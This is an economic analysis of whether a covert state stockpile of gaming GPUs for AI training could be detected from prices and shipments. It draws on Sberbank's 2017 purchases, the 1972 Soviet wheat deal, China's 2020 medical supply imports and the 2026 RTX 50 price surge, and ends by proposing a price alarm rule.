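In June 2017, the newspaper Vedomosti reported that Russian computer shops had almost run out of graphics cards. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and ForkLog's *Cryptocurrency Boom Causes Shortage of Graphics Cards Supply in Russia* relayed the story. Shops described customers who bought up to 600 cards at once. The price of one card had risen from 16,000 rubles in spring, about $280, to 30,000. New deliveries took days or weeks. The distributor Treolan said that supplies had tripled in two months and still fell short of demand.

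The two versions give different figures. RT put the price rise at nearly 80 percent since spring, while ForkLog had prices nearly doubling in 45 days. RT quoted a mining entrepreneur who thought Russia had 5 to 7 percent of the world's mining, while ForkLog quoted a bank employee who thought the country had 5 to 7 times as many miners as at the start of the year. These two estimates may come from a single figure that was misreported.

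People blamed cryptocurrency miners for the shortage, and the timing fitted. Moscow's IT department had found that graphics cards cost an average of 9,300 rubles in the first quarter of 2017 and that some were getting cheaper, according to *Sberbank may be to blame for the shortage of video cards in Russia*. The price of bitcoin then tripled between the end of March and mid-June, and AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, reported a rush of demand for graphics cards in June.

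The other explanation came at Sberbank's Data Science Day in Moscow, which HSE's *Second Summer School on Bayesian Methods in Deep Learning announced* dates to 11 November. Sberbank is Russia's largest bank, and the central bank then owned just over half of it. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior vice president, said Sberbank should apologize for "some shortfall in the video card market" because it had bought cards for its artificial intelligence laboratory. He said cards would soon be back in the shops, since the bank had what it needed.

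If he was right, shops, a distributor and a national newspaper noticed the shortage, and some shops noticed the bulk orders, but they named the wrong buyer. The real buyer became known about five months later because one of its own executives mentioned it on stage.

### Did Sberbank really cause it?

According to his biography at Skoltech, a technology institute near Moscow, Vedyakhin oversaw the AI laboratory at the time, so he was in a position to know. He also had a reason to make the laboratory sound big, since he was speaking to several hundred machine-learning specialists at the bank's own event. The apology may have been partly a joke. Sberbank does not seem to have published how many cards it bought, so outsiders cannot check the claim directly.

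Treolan's statement makes it hard to believe that Sberbank alone caused the shortage. Suppose Russia normally took 2 percent of the roughly 10 million boards sold worldwide in a quarter, or about 67,000 a month. If supplies tripled for two months, Russians received about 270,000 more cards than usual, and shops still ran out. To buy all the extra cards, Sberbank would have had to spend over 4 billion rubles (about $75 million) at spring prices, and running them at 150 watts each would have taken about 40 megawatts. Both figures are far too high for a bank's laboratory in 2017. The 2 percent is a guess, and Treolan may have been describing only its own deliveries. If it had a tenth of the Russian market, it would have handled 27,000 extra cards, still a lot for one laboratory.

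The type of card also points to miners. A card that cost $280 in spring was a midrange model, the kind miners favoured. An AI laboratory with a bank's budget would more likely have chosen Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, which had 11 GB of memory and a list price of $699. The reports don't name the models that ran out. If they were mostly AMD's, the bank is very unlikely to have been the main buyer, because AI software already ran much better on Nvidia's cards.

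Cards were also running out in other countries, where Sberbank had no obvious reason to buy them. TechPowerUp's *Ethereum Mining Wipes Out Radeon Inventory, AMD Stock Rallies* (2017) reported on 7 June that miners had bought nearly all of AMD's Radeon cards and that some used ones cost more than they had at launch. *Cryptomining Demand Drives Exceptionally High Graphics Card Shipments in Q2 2017* (Oh, 2017) cited Jon Peddie Research's view that Ethereum mining had caused an unprecedented rise in that quarter's shipments. Miners could also explain the AliExpress rush, though gamers might have ordered from China after finding shops at home empty.

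The bank could still have worsened the shortage. Five orders of 600 would be 3,000 cards, less than 1 percent of the 400,000 that, on the assumptions above, reached Russia in those two months. Orders of that size could empty several shops in a week without moving the national price much. Perhaps Vedyakhin knew of a few such orders, read about the shortage in the newspapers and connected the two.

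Comparing Russian graphics card prices with prices elsewhere might have distinguished a Russian buyer from a worldwide boom. A purchase by Sberbank should have raised Russian prices more than prices elsewhere, with the gap limited by the cost of importing cards, while mining demand should have raised prices everywhere. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, which would have needed a price series for the same model in Moscow and, say, Berlin, from before March 2017, corrected for the exchange rate and tax.

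The bank's statement also left unclear what the cards were for. CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language cryptocurrency site, described rumours that Sberbank was mining with them. The site considered it notable that a government-linked financial institution had collected the hardware and then publicly apologised.

*Sberbank may be to blame for the shortage of video cards in Russia* calls the true cause hard to establish, and that still seems right. Miners probably caused most of the shortage and the bank some of it. This is worse for an analyst than the popular explanation that Sberbank caused all of it, which would at least show that an AI buyer can produce a large, visible signal, even if people misread it. If the bank bought a few thousand cards during a boom, no one could have told the effect of its purchase apart from that of mining.

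The most useful evidence in Russia was the size of the orders, which shops saw but price charts did not show. Just 50 orders of 600 cards would make a stockpile of 30,000. But a shop cannot tell from the size of an order alone whether the buyer is a miner or a laboratory, and a buyer who wanted to hide would split the order.

### The Soviet wheat purchases of 1972

In July and August 1972, Soviet buyers contracted for about 440 million bushels (12 million tons) of American wheat, worth roughly $700 million, according to Wikipedia's *1973 United States–Soviet Union wheat deal*. The purchase averaged about $1.59 a bushel and equaled more than a quarter of an American harvest of about 1.5 billion bushels.

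The Soviet Union badly needed to buy grain. Its harvest was poor, and the CIA's *Some Aspects of Recent Soviet Grain Purchases* explains that its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had started a livestock programme that required more grain than the country grew even in good years. Sellers would have raised their prices if they had known how much grain the country needed, so the Soviet buyers dealt with several American exporters separately, and each exporter knew only its own sales.

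An American subsidy then kept rising domestic prices from making the Soviet buyers pay more or buy less. To make American wheat competitive abroad, the Department of Agriculture let exporters sell at a fixed, low target price and paid them the difference from the domestic price. In a hypothetical case with a $1.60 target and a $2.00 domestic price, the exporter would still charge $1.60 and collect 40 cents from the government. The effect on prices was also delayed because exporters can sign a sale before they buy the wheat from farmers, so the contract need not move the price on the day it is signed.

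Before the Soviet grain deals became public, prices apparently rose too little to alert American farmers. The Washington Star reported that the secrecy led many of them to sell their wheat cheap. They would have held out for more if the market price had already reflected a purchase of that size. After the news broke, prices of some grains more than doubled, according to Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting*. If supply was fixed and the demand elasticity was 0.5, taking 28 percent of the harvest would raise the price by 93 percent. The eventual rise was therefore about what a purchase of that size should cause, but much of it came late. Other demand was also strong that year, so the Soviet purchases probably did not cause all of it.

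The news came from a caller, not from anyone's analysis of prices. According to the Washington Star, it broke in August after a "John Smith", who claimed to belong to a British intelligence unit, telephoned a trade publication several times. Nobody established who he was.

The American government had better clues than prices. In July it had signed an agreement offering Moscow up to $750 million in credit over three years for grain, so it knew that the Soviet Union meant to buy. It also knew about the poor harvest. The Washington Star found that Department of Agriculture staff prepared two reports on the Soviet wheat crop in July and August, and that the department suppressed both. Time reported that officials still did not know how much the Soviet buyers had contracted for. In two months, the wheat contracts alone were worth nearly as much as the three-year credit.

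Some of the missing information may have been elsewhere in the same department. Representative John Melcher asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine how information flowed between the Commodity Exchange Authority and the rest of the Department of Agriculture. The Authority supervised the futures markets, where traders buy and sell grain for later delivery. Melcher also wanted to know whether exporters had profited unduly from inside information about Soviet needs.

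A 1976 GAO follow-up records that the department suspended the subsidy in September 1972. By then the department had committed to paying over $300 million on the Russian and other export sales, according to *The Russian Wheat Deal Hindsight vs. Foresight*, an October 1973 analysis. The GAO thought many of the sales could have gone ahead with smaller subsidies.

In 1973, Congress responded by requiring exporters to report their sales to the government, rather than by asking for better price analysis. An equivalent rule for graphics cards would require distributors to report large orders. Even with mandatory reports, the government struggled to follow Soviet buying. In 1975 it persuaded Moscow to accept a long-range sales arrangement, partly to reduce the secrecy. *Issues Surrounding the Management of Agricultural Exports* (1977), a GAO review that covered the Soviet purchases of 1974 and 1975,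 concluded that the reporting system still needed to provide accurate and timely data.

### Chinese medical supplies in 2020

On 1 May 2020, the US Department of Homeland Security finished a four-page intelligence report on China's trade in masks, gowns and other medical goods. According to KFF Health News' *Intelligence Report Suggests China Hid Early Outbreak Information*, its analysts concluded that Chinese leaders had "intentionally concealed the severity" of the coronavirus in early January, and argued that they had done so to stock up before other countries did.

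The analysts used customs data on quantities rather than prices. They compared trade in 38 types of medical supplies from October 2019 to February 2020 with earlier periods, according to NBC News' *DHS report*. In January, China imported 278 percent more surgical masks, 72 percent more gowns and 32 percent more gloves, while its exports of many of the same goods fell. In February, other countries' imports of critical medical supplies from China also fell significantly.

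According to an Associated Press story carried by PBS, the report found a 95 percent probability that the changes in China's imports and exports were outside the normal range. That probability applies to whether the trade was unusual, not whether anybody meant to deceive. A country in an epidemic will import more masks whether or not it is honest about the epidemic. With 38 products, about two would also fall outside a 95 percent range by chance in an ordinary period, although chance can't explain mask imports at nearly four times their usual level.

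Monthly totals make intent even harder to judge. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people, and they locked down Wuhan three days later. Masks that arrived in the last week of January may have been ordinary emergency purchases, but the monthly figure combines them with anything bought quietly in the first week. Much of the February fall in exports also has an innocent explanation, because lockdowns and an extended New Year holiday had closed many Chinese factories. China made about half of the world's masks, so its normal imports were probably small, and a 278 percent rise may not have been large relative to the world market.

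Stronger evidence of concealment would have to come from how China handled its information. The DHS analysts accused it of "denying there were export restrictions and obfuscating and delaying provision of its trade data". China's customs office published its January and February figures together, in early March. This delay might have hidden a purchase, but disruption from a lockdown could also have caused it. Other countries' customs records can fill some of the gap because they include exports to China.

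Some of the buying was hardly hidden. The Los Angeles Times article *China hid severity of coronavirus to hoard supplies, according to DHS report* (2020) carried a February photograph of a worker in California checking goggles bound for China. By the time the DHS analysts finished their report, many countries had been short of masks for weeks, so it came too late to help anyone buy earlier and mainly served to assign blame.

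The Homeland Security report reached the press while President Trump was facing criticism for a slow response to the virus, and his opponents accused him of attacking China to deflect it. That is a reason to read the report's claims about intent carefully, but it does not make the import figures wrong. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee urged the department's intelligence office to focus more on China, including by using commercial trade data, and asked to see everything else it had produced on China's actions in the pandemic.

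### How the three cases compare with 30,000 cards

| | Sberbank, 2017 | Soviet wheat, 1972 | Chinese medical supplies, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size against the market | Unknown, probably small | Over a quarter of the US harvest | Mask imports up 278% in a month, probably from a low base |
| Speed | Unknown, at most a few months | About two months | About one month |
| Secrecy | No clear effort to hide | Separate deals with each exporter | Delayed trade data, according to DHS |
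| What outsiders noticed | Empty shops, high prices, orders of 600 cards | Little until August | Shortages, then unusual customs data |
| How the buyer became known | Its executive said so | Anonymous telephone calls | Customs data name the importing country |
| Delay | About five months | About a month | Three to four months |
| In time to act? | No | Too late for the price, but before most deliveries | No |

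Customs data identified the importing country only in the medical case, where the country's identity was never in doubt. Gaming GPUs would be harder to trace, because a $48 million purchase is small compared with trade in the other equipment that shares their tariff codes. If a front company in a third country bought the cards, the records would also show the wrong destination.

The size of a purchase doesn't make the method reliable either. The Soviet buyers took about 28 percent of a year's harvest, while 30,000 cards would be 15 percent of one quarter's sales of a top model on the earlier assumptions. Wheat also had public futures markets, government crop forecasts and a department that paid a subsidy on the exports, yet the purchase became public through a stranger's phone call.

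American officials had some time to respond in 1972 because wheat moves slowly. Deliveries ran until August 1973, so most of the grain was still in the United States when the news broke, and the government could in principle have blocked its export. Buyers take graphics cards with them at purchase, so by the time an analyst can explain a shortage, the cards may already be in a warehouse abroad. The next step would be to find them rather than stop the sale.

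The delays would also leave time for large training runs. If the state had the servers ready, even the one-month delay of 1972 would be long enough for the stockpile to exceed the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and the five-month delay in Russia would be long enough for a run ten times as large.

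## What else moves graphics card prices, and can the causes be told apart?

In 2017, a mining boom hid any effect of Sberbank's purchases on Russian prices. The 2026 market would hide a covert buildup even better. The cheapest RTX 5090 in American shops rose from $2,500 in November 2025 to $9,400 in late October 2026, and ordinary causes can explain the rise without a secret state buyer. An observer looking for such a buyer would first have to estimate how much of the increase those causes account for.

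### The price record, November 2025 to November 2026

The best public record of graphics card prices comes from TechSpot, a hardware site that looks up the cheapest in-stock card of each model at shops in ten countries. In its July survey, TechSpot (2026) treats November 2025 as the low point for prices. That month, American shops sold every card in Nvidia's current RTX 50 generation at about its list price or less, except the RTX 5090, which cost 25 percent more than its $1,999 list price.

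Prices rose in two steps. The first came over the winter and was largest for expensive cards. By February, worldwide prices had risen 31 percent for the RTX 5090 but only 10 to 11 percent for the 8 GB RTX 5060, according to TechRadar (2026). The average price then hardly changed until July. In the August survey, TechSpot (2026) found a rise of 15 percent in a single month, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported a rise of 35 percent over three months.

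The table tracks RTX 5090 prices in the United States and gives the cause each outlet named. The November, July and August prices are from TechSpot, and the December range is from Kundu (2025), *A $5,000 RTX 5090*. The September price is from Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. The October prices are from Lilly (2026), *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand*, and TechRadar (2026), *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed*. The last row is from the Chinese hardware site 天极网, *显卡近三月价格普涨30% RTX 5080 24GB箭在弦上*.

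| Date | RTX 5090 price in the US | Cause the outlet named |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $2,500 | None |
| Late December 2025 | $2,500 to $3,500 for most versions | Memory shortage, though not the cost of the card's own memory |
| July 2026 | $3,980 | Use for AI |
| August 2026 | $4,900 | AI performance and 32 GB of memory |
| Early September 2026 | $4,999 | Parts going to AI data centres |
| 10 October 2026 | $8,045 (Best Buy) | Nvidia reportedly moving the chip to professional cards |
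| Late October 2026 | $9,400 | Memory shortage |
| November 2026 | $5,599 for occasional stock | Memory factories serving data centres first |

The last two rows show how unstable the measure is. TechSpot records the single lowest price among cards in stock, so when only a few shops have any, one sale can raise the figure by thousands of dollars. More common cards show the same effect to a lesser degree. TechSpot's October price for the RTX 5080 was $2,200, while 天极网 reports that the retailer Micro Center was selling one for $1,979.99 on 28 October.

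### Thin launches and reseller bots

New cards often sell out because the maker has too few at launch. Wilson notes that Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 Ti at $399 on 2 December 2020, and that most shops ran out immediately while resellers charged far more. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shifted 75% Of GPU Supply* (2026) described the RTX 5090 as nearly impossible to find at list price since its launch in January 2025.

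Launch shortages usually fade as deliveries catch up. The rest of the RTX 50 generation was back at list price by November 2025, so a premium that lasts much longer than a year needs another explanation. Taiwanese reports describe an RTX 5080 with 24 GB of memory instead of 16, planned for early 2027, although a delay is very likely according to TechRadar. AI buyers would want the extra memory, so a price spike in the card's first months on sale would be weak evidence of hidden AI buyers.

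Bots make any shortage worse. Peddie described how, in 2021, programs searched shop websites for cards and bought them immediately, and their owners mined with the cards while offering them on eBay at a higher price. Bots will buy any card that shops sell below the street price.

The speed of a sell-out is a poor guide to who is buying. On 30 January 2026, Nvidia put a batch of its own cards on sale in Germany at list price. The RTX 5090 sold out in eight minutes, the RTX 5080 in twenty and the RTX 5070 in about three hours, according to TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5090 and 5080 Founders Edition GPUs with MSRP prices* (2026). Compared with TechSpot's German prices for February, the savings work out to 38, 15 and 8 percent. The cards with bigger savings sold out faster, and a reseller would have hurried to buy them as much as an AI lab.

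### Memory and other parts

Most outlets blame memory for the 2026 price rises. Factories can use the same capacity to make either high-bandwidth memory for data-centre chips or GDDR7, the newest memory for gaming GPUs, and AI companies outbid everyone else for it. Nvidia, one of the big customers, had committed $390 billion to future supplies by late October, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and it attributed the increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

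Rising part costs have pushed up card prices before. In 2021, according to Peddie, the prices of some graphics board components rose as much as 70 percent in about half a year. The memory shortage that began in late 2025 is larger. By July 2026, the price of DDR5, the ordinary memory in PCs, had more than quadrupled in eight months.

Reports at the turn of the year disagreed about how much memory costs affected card prices. Kundu relayed claims from China and South Korea that the coming price increases had nothing to do with GDDR7 because the makers had fixed their contract prices before the memory crisis. Vjestica, in *Nvidia RTX 5090 could cost $5000 soon*, quoted an insider who put memory at over 80 percent of manufacturing cost. Both reports drew on the South Korean outlet Newsis.

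The two claims may apply to different months, because fixed contracts and old stock delay price increases. In July, retailers told TechSpot that a 16 GB GeForce card cost them 10 to 15 percent more than a few weeks earlier, but they still had cards in stock that they had bought at the old price. Most GeForce prices rose by about 20 percent the next month.

TechSpot had estimated that a tripling of GDDR7 prices would add at least $250 to a 16 GB card, or about $16 per gigabyte. The table compares this estimate with the price rises in American shops (own calculations from TechSpot's prices).

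| Card | Memory | November 2025 | August 2026 | Rise | Rise per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 | 8 GB GDDR6 | $250 | $300 | $50 | $6 |
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB GDDR7 | $290 | $450 | $160 | $20 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 8GB | 8 GB GDDR7 | $340 | $500 | $160 | $20 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | 16 GB GDDR7 | $400 | $730 | $330 | $21 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB GDDR7 | $480 | $800 | $320 | $27 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB GDDR7 | $730 | $1,050 | $320 | $20 |
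| RTX 5080 | 16 GB GDDR7 | $980 | $1,550 | $570 | $36 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB GDDR7 | $2,500 | $4,900 | $2,400 | $75 |
| RX 9060 XT 8GB | 8 GB GDDR6 | $275 | $360 | $85 | $11 |
| RX 9060 XT 16GB | 16 GB GDDR6 | $350 | $460 | $110 | $7 |
| RX 9070 | 16 GB GDDR6 | $540 | $630 | $90 | $6 |
| RX 9070 XT | 16 GB GDDR6 | $580 | $750 | $170 | $11 |

Four GeForce cards with very different prices all went up by about $20 per gigabyte of memory, which is strong evidence that memory drove their increases. Cards with the older GDDR6 memory went up by $6 to $11 per gigabyte.

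Memory costs can't explain the RTX 5090's price rise. If 16 GB became $250 more expensive when prices tripled, 32 GB cost about $250 before the crisis and $750 after. Even a sixfold rise, which Tom's Hardware reports for PC memory over twelve months, would add only $1,250. The card's price was up $2,400 in August and $6,900 in late October. Sellers who add a percentage margin at every step would raise the price by more than the added memory cost, but hardly by five times as much. The 80 percent claim doesn't fit this card either, since it would leave less than $190 for the board, the cooler and one of the largest chips Nvidia makes.

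### Tariffs and exchange rates

A tariff or a falling currency raises the price of every imported card in one country by a similar percentage. *Desktop GPU Shipments Surge To 4-Year High* (Lilly, 2026) quotes Peddie listing "tariff flip-flops" with war and the memory shortage among the year's shocks, but he gave no estimate of their effect on prices.

Comparing countries gives a rough upper limit on the effect of tariffs. In spring 2026, graphics cards cost 22 percent more in the United States than at the reference date and 9.5 percent more in Australia, according to Wccftech's *Australia Buyers Pay Just 9.5% More For GPUs* (2026). American tariffs might account for some of that 12.5-point gap. But by July, Canada had the most inflated prices of TechSpot's ten countries, even though Canadian shoppers don't pay American import duties.

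Exchange rates are easier to rule out because they are public. TechSpot converts each American list price into local currency and adds local tax, which gives an RX 9070 XT a fair price of 944 Australian dollars. Australian shops sold it for 900 in July. In India, the price of the cheapest RTX 5050 rose 53 percent between July and August, while the RTX 5080 rose 16 percent and the 16 GB RX 9060 XT rose 12 percent. A fall in the rupee would have raised all three prices by about the same proportion, so most of the jump in the cheapest card had another cause.

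### Chips that go to data centres instead

Nvidia has little reason to favour gamers when supplies are short. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 93 percent of the company's revenue. Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) reports a claim that Nvidia allocates memory by how much it can earn per gigabyte. At list price, the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti brings in $27 per gigabyte, the 8 GB version $47 and the RTX 5080 $62. If the claim is true, the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti would be among the first to run short.

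Reports of actual production cuts are plentiful but unreliable. Most go back to Board Channels, a Chinese forum for people in the trade, or to anonymous sources:

- In January 2026, HotHardware passed on a forum post according to which the RTX 5060, the RTX 5070 and the 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti would make up about 75 percent of supply.
- Kundu (2026), in *Nvidia is reportedly cutting RTX 50-series production to focus on AI demand*, repeated a YouTube channel's claim of a 15 to 20 percent cut through at least the third quarter, with the RTX 5060 disappearing from the market.
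- UA.News' *Nvidia will cut production of graphics processors for gaming graphics cards* (2026) described a cut of 30 to 40 percent in the first half of the year and another of 20 to 30 percent from November to January.

The first two contradict each other about the RTX 5060, and in July shops in most of the ten countries sold it at close to list price. Deep cuts are also hard to reconcile with shipments. Nvidia supplied about 11.25 million desktop GPUs in the second quarter, its most since 2017, and the industry shipped 24.3 million boards in the first half of 2026, up from 20.8 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Perhaps older models made up for the cuts, or the cuts were measured against a plan for higher production.

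In October, two frequent leakers of hardware news claimed that Nvidia had stopped selling GB202, the RTX 5090's chip, for gaming GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* explains why that would be profitable. The RTX Pro 5500, a professional card, has as many cores as the RTX 5090 and 84 GB of memory, and the top professional card with the same chip sells for about $15,000. Nvidia denied that it had ended the RTX 5090. Still, one laptop maker reported "massive price increases and extremely limited supply", according to TechRadar's *Can Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU get even more expensive*.

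An unannounced production cut is the hardest of these causes to identify by watching shops, because it looks just like a hidden buyer taking cards from distributors.

### Export rules, miners and lawful AI buyers

The surge in China in October 2023 showed that an export announcement can raise prices before it stops any shipments. New American export controls appeared in mid-November 2026, and Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected performance to stay strong despite them because demand far exceeded supply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Within about a week, UA.News reported that the board maker Colorful had raised its Chinese list price for the RTX 5090 D V2, a version for the Chinese market, by up to 3,300 yuan ($491), and linked the rise to the shortage of cards. Because the new controls and the shortage coincided, we can't tell from the date or size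 of the increase which one mattered.

Cryptocurrency mining helped double graphics card resale prices in 2021 and returned on a smaller scale in March 2026 with the coin Pearl, though observers can at least see how large a mining network is.

AI developers can also buy gaming cards openly. AI Impacts notes that as early as 2017, analysts thought as much as 10 percent of Nvidia's reported gaming revenue came from AI development. VGC's *Nvidia has reportedly stopped producing RTX 5090 cards* (2026) says that AI companies are buying up the most powerful gaming GPUs, and TweakTown also mentions hobbyists who run models at home, but neither gives figures. In November 2025, the RTX 5090 sold at a 25 percent premium while every other GeForce card sold at about list price. That premium is perhaps the best measure of AI demand in a calm market, though Nvidia's lack of competition at the high end probably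 accounts for part of it.

### The pattern each cause should leave

| Cause | Cards that should rise most | Where | Board shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin launch | The new model | Everywhere | Rising from a low start |
| Reseller bots | Any card that shops sell below street price | Where shops hold to list price | No change |
| Memory costs | All, in proportion to gigabytes | Everywhere | Down |
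| Tariff or weak currency | All, by a similar percentage | One country | Down there |
| Production shift | Cards with the diverted chip or much memory | Everywhere | Down |
| Export rule | The restricted card and the next best | The restricted country first | Up until the rule starts, then down |
| Mining | Most hashes per dollar | Everywhere | Up |
| Lawful AI buying | Fast cards with much memory | Everywhere | Up |
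| Covert buildup | Fast cards with much memory | Country of purchase first | Up, by too little to see |

These are predictions for one cause acting alone. In 2026, at least four acted together.

### Sorting cards by their marginal buyer

In Wilson's model, miners set the price of the cards that give the most hashes per dollar, and his regressions roughly agreed. A similar formula for AI, which nobody seems to have tested, would be:

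V = w × F × s × T

The most an AI user would pay for a card depends on its arithmetic speed, how much a unit of speed earns in a month, how many months the card will be used, and the share of AI jobs that fit in its memory. The card's price is either that amount or what the last gamer to buy one would pay, whichever is higher. When AI demand grows, a unit of speed earns more, which raises the prices of cards whose marginal buyers are AI users. The prices of other cards don't change.

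AI buyers, unlike miners, lose performance when they split work across cards. Two cards with half the hash rate earn a miner as much as one full-speed card, but an AI model that needs 30 GB runs worse on two 16 GB cards than on one 32 GB card because the two cards must keep exchanging data. AI buying should therefore raise the prices of top-end cards and of the cheapest cards with a decent amount of memory.

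The American prices fit this quite well. Between November 2025 and August 2026, the RTX 5090 rose 96 percent and the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti 83 percent, the largest increases in the table. In November, the 16 GB 5060 Ti offered more memory per dollar than any other RTX 50 card. But its price also rose by the same $20 per gigabyte as cards no AI buyer wants, and if Nvidia allocated memory by earnings, it would cut this card's supply first, so all three explanations predict the same result.

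The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti allow a cleaner comparison, since they have the same chip and differ only in memory. The extra 8 GB cost $60 in November and $230 in August. For AMD's RX 9060 XT, also sold in both sizes, the difference rose from $75 to $100. AI users mostly avoid AMD, so the larger increase for the Nvidia card looks like AI demand. But the AMD card uses GDDR6 and the Nvidia card uses GDDR7, so a shortage limited to GDDR7 would produce the same pattern. Contract prices for both kinds of memory could separate the two explanations, if an analyst could get them.

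The model works best when retail memory costs are steady, as they were from April to July 2026. Over those months, the price of the RTX 5090 rose 12 percent across the ten countries, while the 16 GB RTX 5080 and 5070 Ti were flat and the 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti fell 5 percent. A cost increase would have raised the prices of the 16 GB cards too. That leaves AI demand or a reduced supply of the RTX 5090's chip, and price alone can't distinguish them. The price formula also gives about the same increase for a hidden purchase of 30,000 cards, if buyers and sellers react moderately.

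Gamers who switch cards can also obscure the cause of a price rise. In October, when American shops had almost no RTX 5090s left, the price of the RTX 5080 rose 39 percent in a month, and TechSpot described it as the top remaining choice for gaming. An analyst could wrongly attribute that rise to AI firms moving down a tier.

Professional cards might help tell the causes apart, since gamers don't buy them. In July, an RTX Pro 4500 with 32 GB cost about $3,100, less than an RTX 5090, though its chip was slower. By late October, the RTX 5090 cost $294 per gigabyte of memory, and the 96 GB professional card cost about $156. A buyer who needed memory and kept paying more for the RTX 5090 might have a reason to avoid the professional sales channel. But the RTX 5090 cost 43 cents per core, compared with 62 cents for the professional card, so a buyer who needed speed had an innocent reason to choose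 it.

### Comparing countries

Comparing one country's prices with prices elsewhere might have settled the Russian case of 2017, but it would have misled an analyst in 2026.

From April to July, the price of the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti rose 14 percent in the United States, while in the other nine countries it changed by between minus 3 and plus 6 percent. A month later it rose in all ten countries, by 8 to 37 percent. The likeliest explanation is that American shops ran out of old stock first. Until the price rose everywhere, the same figures would also have fit a hidden buyer in America collecting cheap memory.

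Ordinary differences between countries are also too large for the test. In October, the price of the RTX 5080 rose 39 percent in the United States, 40 percent in Germany and 8 percent in the United Kingdom. For the RTX 5090, the American price was 4.7 times list, or about $9,400, and the average across ten countries was 3.62 times list, according to HeadTopics' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50シリーズ供給不足で価格高騰、5090は希望小売価格の約3倍に*. A Japanese shop offered one for 1,098,000 yen, about $6,900 at the article's exchange rate. At those prices, a trader could have bought cards in Tokyo and sold them in New York for $2,500 more each, before tax and shipping, so either trade was slow or few Americans paid $9,400.

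Prices can differ almost as much within one country. On the same day at the end of October, shops in the Chinese city of Jinan asked 4,000 yuan for an RTX 5060, while shops in Nanchang asked 4,800.

### New cards against used ones

Higher memory chip prices raise the cost of making new graphics cards, but not of cards already sold. Used prices still rise with new ones because buyers switch between them, but they should rise evenly across models. AI demand should raise prices more for old cards with a lot of memory than for other old cards, as it seems to have done with the RTX 3090 in China. The RTX 3080 is the natural comparison because it came out at the same time, is not much slower in games and originally had 10 GB of memory instead of 24 GB.

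This test was less reliable in 2026 because Pearl's miners were renting RTX 3090s from March, so a widening gap between the two cards would have pointed to mining as much as to AI. Panic also moves used prices. 天极网 reports that a dealer in Jinan offered 3,900 yuan for a used 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti while new ones sold for 3,000-odd. Few AI buyers want an 8 GB card, so the dealer probably expected the next delivery to cost more, or knew that nobody could get a new card at the posted price.

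### Prices against shipments

Prices and sales rise together when more people want cards, but when fewer cards arrive, prices rise and sales fall. Both patterns appeared in 2026. In the second quarter, sales of high-end boards rose along with their prices as buyers rushed to beat further increases. In the third quarter, prices jumped and shipments fell 9.9 percent. Shops in China also saw sales fall as prices rose in October. One in Nanchang had sold a little over 200 PCs or parts orders in a month, down from more than 500 before the increases.

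If scarcer supply alone caused the third quarter's fall in shipments, the fall gives a rough demand elasticity. Prices over the quarter averaged about 13 percent above their July level. The 9.9 percent fall in shipments implies an elasticity of about 0.9, and a fall of 21 percent, measured against the usual summer growth, implies about 2 (own calculation). Both are within the range assumed for the price-impact formula, but they are probably too high because demand had also weakened. IT之家's *JPR 报告 2026Q3 全球桌面独显出货量* (2026) lists the reasons Peddie's firm gave, including purchases brought forward into earlier quarters, a lack of new models and PC makers who had already restocked.

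Peddie reports that shipments of data-centre boards rose 29 percent in the same quarter. Gaming shipments fell, which suggests that parts moved from gaming cards to data-centre boards, although data-centre sales were growing anyway.

For a covert buildup, this comparison would work only with monthly figures for a single model, because 30,000 cards disappear in the market-wide counts.

### The same cards, whoever buys them

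Suppose all the tests pointed the same way: the fastest cards with the most memory rose in price, cheap 8 GB cards stayed flat, memory contracts hadn't changed, old RTX 3090s rose faster than RTX 3080s, and shipments were steady. An analyst could then say with some confidence that people were buying gaming GPUs for AI, but not who was buying them. A start-up fitting out a server room, a university, a reseller supplying either of them, and a ministry stockpiling in secret all want the same few models for the same reasons and pay the same price.

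Lawful buyers also purchase enough cards that a state's purchases could be hidden among theirs. If only 1 percent of the 11.25 million desktop GPUs that Nvidia shipped in the second quarter of 2026 went to AI users, those users received 112,500 cards in three months, nearly four times a stockpile of 30,000. The 1 percent is a guess, well below the 10 percent of revenue that analysts suspected in 2017.

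## How often would a price alarm be right?

An analyst cannot tell from prices alone whether a ministry or a start-up is buying the cards, so a spike can only change the odds of a covert buildup. How much the odds change depends on how often prices spike for other reasons. Counting those spikes requires an exact definition of a spike, because prices have looked high for much of the past decade.

### An alarm rule, tried on the RTX 5090

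Suppose an analyst records the lowest in-stock price of each card every day. The alarm sounds when a card's price has stayed more than 30 percent above its six-month average for four weeks. The six months end the day before those four weeks begin, so the spike doesn't raise the average it is compared with.

The four-week wait filters out short jumps, which can be large. On 30 November 2026, Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) listed ten versions of the card in Germany at 9 to 19 percent below their two-week highs. Hardwareluxx could not tell whether this was a brief correction or whether most buyers willing to pay such prices had already bought.

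The table applies the rule to American RTX 5090 prices. The averages are calculated for this reference, assuming that prices moved in a straight line between surveys. The September and October prices come from UNIAN's *Геймери залишаться без ПК*, a Ukrainian news report, and the others from TechSpot. The first average also uses a September 2025 price of $2,250 from Tom's Hardware.

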